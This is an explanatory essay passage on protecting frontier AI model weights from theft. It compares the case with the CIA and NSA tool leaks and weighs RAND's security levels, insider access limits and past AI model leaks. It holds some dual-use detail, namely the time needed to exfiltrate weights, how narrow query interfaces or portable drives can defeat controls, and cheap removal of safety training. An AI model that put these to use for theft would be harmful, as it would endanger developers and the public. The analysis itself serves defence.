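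One answer is to build SL5 protection, and to start early because some of it will take years. Ladish considers this one of the more tractable problems in AI safety because it requires a lot of engineering but no new fundamental science. Nevo adds that each improvement makes an attack harder and so reduces the number of attackers capable of one, which makes the effort worthwhile even if the top level stays out of reach. He also told AI Frontiers, for *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), that most of a lab's staff do not need to read the weights directly, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups.

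The main reply is that if only one company paid for SL5, it would fall behind its rivals. Ladish himself guesses that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, and RAND's work suggested to him that the research could take five years. He doubts that commercial incentives will lead companies to go beyond SL3, or SL4 in a few cases.

Others have decided that a commercial developer cannot secure its models against states and should therefore plan for theft. This view came up in 2026 in the debate over Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the company matches safeguards to its models' capabilities. The best reason for it is that companies sell AI over the internet. A copy of a model on a classified government network may be reasonably safe, but the same weights also sit in data centres that must stay online to serve customers. Disconnecting those data centres would cost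 a company almost all its income, and building servers that could resist a state might delay its training of new models by months or years.

A developer planning for theft would have to do more than train its model to refuse dangerous requests. Ladish's group removed the safety training from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, for a few hundred dollars. Before training a model, the developer would need to consider what would happen if a hostile state had it without any safeguards.

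One objection to this view is that a developer could keep its most dangerous models, such as those that automate AI research, on isolated servers for its own use instead of selling them. Aschenbrenner also warns against fatalism. He argues that security only has to keep ahead of the effort spies are actually making, and in 2024 he thought China was not yet making its greatest effort. Developers can also prepare for theft while trying to prevent it, and RAND regards both protecting the weights and planning for the harm from a stolen model as important.

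One argument for publishing model weights is that attempts to keep them secret will fail anyway. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a version of this argument in an open letter of July 2024. He wrote that America's adversaries are good at espionage and most technology companies are badly placed to stop them, so keeping models closed would mainly disadvantage the United States and its allies. Openness can also help defenders. According to Nolan, some security experts and software developers wanted Anthropic to release Mythos so that everyone could use it to find and fix flaws.

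The history of the NSA's tools suggests that publishing model weights would do more harm than losing them to one state. APT31 used its copy of an NSA exploit quietly, whereas WannaCry came after the Shadow Brokers had published EternalBlue. Publication also arms every criminal group and every other state, and nobody can undo it. Zuckerberg has since become more guarded. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open source, because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns.

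Aschenbrenner and Gladstone AI want the government to take a leading part in protecting the most advanced AI. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert, who estimates that China could probably still take the weights if it made them its first priority, even after a crash programme by private companies. The expert thinks getting the risk below 10% would more or less require a government project. Aschenbrenner argues that only the state can vet staff intensely, threaten leakers with prison and draw on the NSA's knowledge of how states attack. Harris and Harris of Gladstone AI add that data centres have to be designed for security from the start, and that Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast does not suit the work.

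The leaks count against this proposal more directly than against the others, because it was the government's intelligence agencies that lost their tools. The CIA ran DevLAN without basic safeguards, even though the network held some of the agency's most valuable secrets. Aschenbrenner concedes that the government's record is imperfect but sees no other institution that could do the job. Ladish draws a more moderate lesson and favours a partnership between the government and companies. He thinks technology companies have the best defensive engineers, while the government has the best attackers, whom companies need to test their defences.

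The government's defenders can answer that agencies learn from their losses. Anne Neuberger became the NSA's chief risk officer after Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret NSA documents in 2013. She told AI Frontiers that the agency had to accept that trusted insiders could be a threat. It began to monitor staff for unusual behaviour and to require two people to approve sensitive decisions. The Shadow Brokers surfaced three years after Snowden's leak, but that may not count against the reforms, because nobody has established when the tools left the NSA. They may have been gone before the new controls were in place.

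## Testing the comparison premise by premise

The argument starts from the premise that agencies with the motive, money and expertise to protect their tools lost them anyway. That description fits the CIA as a whole, but it doesn't fit DevLAN very well.

### How hard the CIA tried

Vault 7 is weak evidence of how well a capable agency can protect its secrets when it does its best, because the theft was mostly the result of neglect. DevLAN lacked safeguards that the CIA already used on its main staff network. The CIA task force thought that monitoring and proper server audits could have deterred or detected the theft, and "possibly prevented" it.

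The "Gold" folder on DevLAN was harder to get into than the rest of the network, and at several terabytes it was also harder to export. It held the final versions of all the tools developed on DevLAN, along with source code. The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have Gold. WikiLeaks had been publishing material from Stash, the programmers' code store, even though Gold contained newer versions that were easier to use.

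That last clue is weak, because WikiLeaks had promised to hold back the cyberweapons' code and might have kept quiet about Gold for that reason. The task force also put the possible loss as high as 34 terabytes, which would be more than enough to include the folder. But if the task force's judgement was right, modest extra protection was enough to keep an insider with administrator rights from taking the most valuable files on a badly run network.

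The NSA's loss can't be classified as neglect or as a failure of good defences, since nobody has established how its tools got out.

Supporters of the argument can reply that they expect AI companies to neglect security too. The CIA's hackers neglected it because they were under pressure to deliver, and AI companies are under similar pressure from their rivals. RAND warned in 2024 that the fast pace of machine learning work leads developers to compromise on security and rely on unaudited components. It thought the resulting infrastructure was less secure than most software engineers are used to.

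This reply works well for predicting whether someone will steal a model, because thefts made possible by neglect count too. It matters less for deciding whether protection is possible, because a company that loses its weights the way the CIA lost its tools will have skipped measures that were already available.

### What the known leaks leave out

Famous losses are a poor guide to how often they happen. Forecasting them requires knowing what share of well-guarded secrets is stolen, but the public doesn't know how many have been stolen or how many exist.

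Newspapers don't report when an intelligence agency keeps its exploits secure for another year, so anyone who reasons only from known leaks will tend to overestimate how often protection fails. Undetected thefts have the opposite effect, because they are failures that nobody counts. The Chinese group APT31 copied an NSA exploit years before anyone outside could prove it, and other thieves may have done the same without leaving evidence.

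Suppose an agency has 100 collections of files as valuable as DevLAN's, and the public knows of three thefts. If there were no others, thieves have taken 3% of the collections. If they took another 30 without anyone noticing, the figure is 33%. This invented example shows why the two biases can't simply cancel out, because the number of undetected thefts doesn't depend on the number of secrets that stayed safe.

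Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. RAND concluded that an analysis based only on detected operations would underestimate advanced attacks. Its own method has the opposite limitation. For each way of stealing weights, RAND looked for real cases in which attackers had succeeded. Such cases can show that an attack is possible, but not how often defenders stop one.

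Some evidence about network isolation doesn't depend on famous leaks. Many classified American networks are not supposed to communicate with the internet, and they automatically test whether they can. One expert told RAND that such networks had about 300 unintended communication events a year. This is one person's figure, and RAND does not specify whether it applies to each network or to all of them together. Unintended connections also only create opportunities for theft. Still, the figure suggests that networks described as isolated are often less isolated than their owners intend.

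*Air gapped network threats*, a leaked entry from Intellipedia, the US intelligence agencies' internal encyclopedia, gives an older example. In 2003 and 2004, viruses infected computers on classified military networks, apparently through unauthorised internet connections. Nobody had aimed the viruses at classified systems, so a deliberate attacker could presumably have got in too.

At a hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that an AI tool, Anthropic's Mythos, "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to the head of the NSA. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) later reported a more limited account from an official. Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had been testing the systems together, and the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours.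 The official said this did not mean that it could exploit them in that time.

Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that the agencies were probing their own defences, and nobody has claimed that an outsider got in. The official's account is more specific than Warner's second-hand remark, but it comes from one unnamed person, and the NSA declined to comment. Both accounts support the view that classified systems contain serious flaws, but they don't indicate how easily a foreign intruder could reach those systems or how many secrets the agencies have lost.

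Actual intrusions in 2026 affected less sensitive networks. In July a senator disclosed that hackers had got into an unclassified Department of Homeland Security network used to support World Cup matches (DiMolfetta, *House committee wants details on DHS network hack*, 2026). In November hackers breached an unclassified intelligence system belonging to the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. A person familiar with the matter said the disruption was over and had not affected classified systems (DiMolfetta, *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*, 2026). It was unclear who was responsible or what information they had obtained (Associated Press, *An Unclassified CIA System Was Breached in a Cyberattack, AP Source Says*, 2026). These breaches are weak evidence about the networks that hold the most valuable secrets.

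### Hacking tools and model weights compared

Even a reliable figure for how often agencies lose hacking tools would not apply directly to AI companies, because hacking tools and model weights differ in ways that matter to a thief.

| | Hacking tools | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Individual tools are small; a full archive can run to several terabytes | A single leading model can take up a terabyte or more |
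| People who need access | Developers and operators need the files themselves | Many people use the model, but few need to read or copy the file |
| Exposure through online service | None in storage, but using a tool can leave a copy on the target's network | Constant, because the servers that answer customers hold the weights |
| Hardware needed for use | Usually an ordinary computer | Servers with specialised AI chips |
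| Value after disclosure | Falls as software makers fix the flaws and targets learn what to look for | Lasts until better models are widely available; the developer can't fix or recall a copy |

AI developers' biggest advantage is that few people need the file itself. Someone testing a model only sends it text and gets text back, and even an engineer adjusting a model can do much of the work through software that never reveals the weights. RAND recommends such restricted interfaces from SL3 upwards, but they are easy to get wrong. If a function returns one weight per call, someone could call it billions of times and collect the whole model. Many programs for debugging models or studying their inner workings also need full access to the weights, so developers would have to rebuild them or confine that work to an isolated room.

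For SL3, RAND suggests that at most 20 people should be able to copy the weights. Up to 50 could work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 100 could run their own code on them through a connection that limits how much data comes out. Some experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless access is cut to the low tens of people, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary or unworkable.

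Much of what WikiLeaks published in Vault 7 came from shared notes and code that programmers needed to read to do their jobs. This makes Vault 7 a closer precedent for the theft of an AI company's research secrets than for the theft of its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company can keep weights on a few secure servers, whereas its techniques are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Those techniques are also worth stealing, because better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

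Serving models online makes it harder for developers to protect their weights. In 2024, RAND did not think standard products and practices could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Even its SL5 plan, which puts stored weights on a completely isolated network, exempts the copies that serve customers.

A criminal who could run EternalBlue on a laptop might lack the hardware to run a leading AI model, but major states, the thieves that worry people most, would have the chips. Running a model also costs much less than training one. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and less than half a cent to produce about 750 words with such a model.

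A leaked exploit loses value once people install a fix, although EternalBlue remained useful for years because many didn't. A developer can't update a stolen model. The thief's copy will fall behind as newer models appear, so a state that wanted to keep up would have to steal again. But a model that can help someone build a weapon will still be able to do so even when it is outdated.

### How long a theft would take

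Large files help defenders because they take longer to copy. The copying time is roughly the file's size in bits divided by the connection speed. At 1 gigabit per second, the CIA task force's lower estimate of 180 gigabytes would take 24 minutes to copy. An illustrative 2-terabyte model would take about 4.4 hours, so the copying could still be finished overnight. If the company limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same model would take 18.5 days, giving its security team much longer to notice.

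A thief may not need the whole file, though. A model compressed to four bits per weight can still perform well, and part of a model might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the amount worth stealing is at most a tenth of the file's size. For the 2-terabyte model, that is 200 gigabytes, which would take under two days to transfer at the 10-megabit limit.

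RAND's own example limit is far stricter, at 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, 200 gigabytes would take about 57 years. A limit this low could work for a server that a few researchers use, but a busy commercial service sends out much more text. The experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive.

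A limit on network traffic also doesn't slow down someone who can plug a drive into the server, or into another machine on the same side of the limit. They can copy the file at the speed of the drive. A pocket-sized drive that writes 500 megabytes per second would hold the full 2 terabytes after a little over an hour. Peter Williams carried Trenchant's exploits out of the office on a portable drive, even though they came from an isolated network. A developer that limits its network traffic still has to control who can enter the room, what they bring with them and which devices the machines will accept.

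### The CIA's failures and the matching protections

RAND's recommendations for weights cover nearly all the weaknesses that helped Schulte. The table gives the level at which each protection first appears.

| Weakness at the CIA | Protection RAND recommends for weights | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Users shared administrator passwords | A ban on sharing passwords and accounts | SL1 |
| Nobody monitored what users did | Logs of who opened the weights, then automatic detection of unusual activity | SL1, then SL3 |
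| Schulte deleted log files | Logs that nobody can edit | SL2 |
| Most tools were not compartmented | The least access each role needs, then fixed limits on the number of people | SL1, then SL3 |
| Old data stayed available indefinitely | A block on copies that break the security rules, or regular searches for them, then a few central stores and permissions that expire | SL2, then SL3 |
| Schulte restored his own administrator rights | A second person's approval for changes to sensitive code, and a security review before sensitive actions | SL3 |
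| Removable media had no effective controls | USB ports that reject unapproved devices, then a ban on devices near the servers | SL3, then SL4 |
| Departments did not combine warning signs | An insider threat programme, with screening every six months for people who have access | SL3 |

Every row begins at SL3 or below, and DevLAN's shared passwords alone would have made it fail SL1. A company could therefore fix everything that went wrong at the CIA and still be vulnerable to the state operations that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop. The table leaves out the CIA's lack of countermeasures for leaked tools because RAND's report does not cover planning for a stolen model.

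Developers have adopted at least some of these protections. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to its weights and had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems holding them. The two-person rule would have made Schulte's theft harder. Of the industry as a whole, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the basic measures in their plan for protecting research secrets, which build on RAND's levels for weights. Outsiders have little means of checking how well any of this works in practice, and certification doesn't guarantee that it does, since DevLAN had passed its own.

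### Leaks in the AI industry

AI companies have already lost control of some models. In early 2023 Meta was sharing the weights of its Llama model with approved researchers when somebody posted them online for anyone to download. RAND counts this as a case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It says there was arguably a second case, apparently a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. The Llama leak is a poor test of whether a developer can guard its own servers, because Meta had chosen to give copies to outsiders, but it does show how little control a developer has once other people hold the file.

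The unauthorised use of Mythos in April 2026 was a different kind of failure. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online chat got access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training company. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

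The group used the model but did not take its weights, although the headline called this a leak. A developer can cut off an unauthorised user but cannot control someone running a stolen copy. Cutting off access still requires the developer to notice the unauthorised use and act on it, and the group reportedly still had access about two weeks later.

David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access to Mythos. He also concluded that if a random online group could get in, China already had. The first point is reasonable, but the second is a guess. Even if it were right, it would not mean that China had the weights, because usually far more people can use a model than can copy it.

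None of these incidents involved a thief taking a leading model's weights from the developer's own servers. Unnamed insiders told Gladstone AI that states were regularly doing this, but they offered no case that outsiders could check. The public would generally learn of such a theft only if the company detected and disclosed it, or if the thief published the weights.
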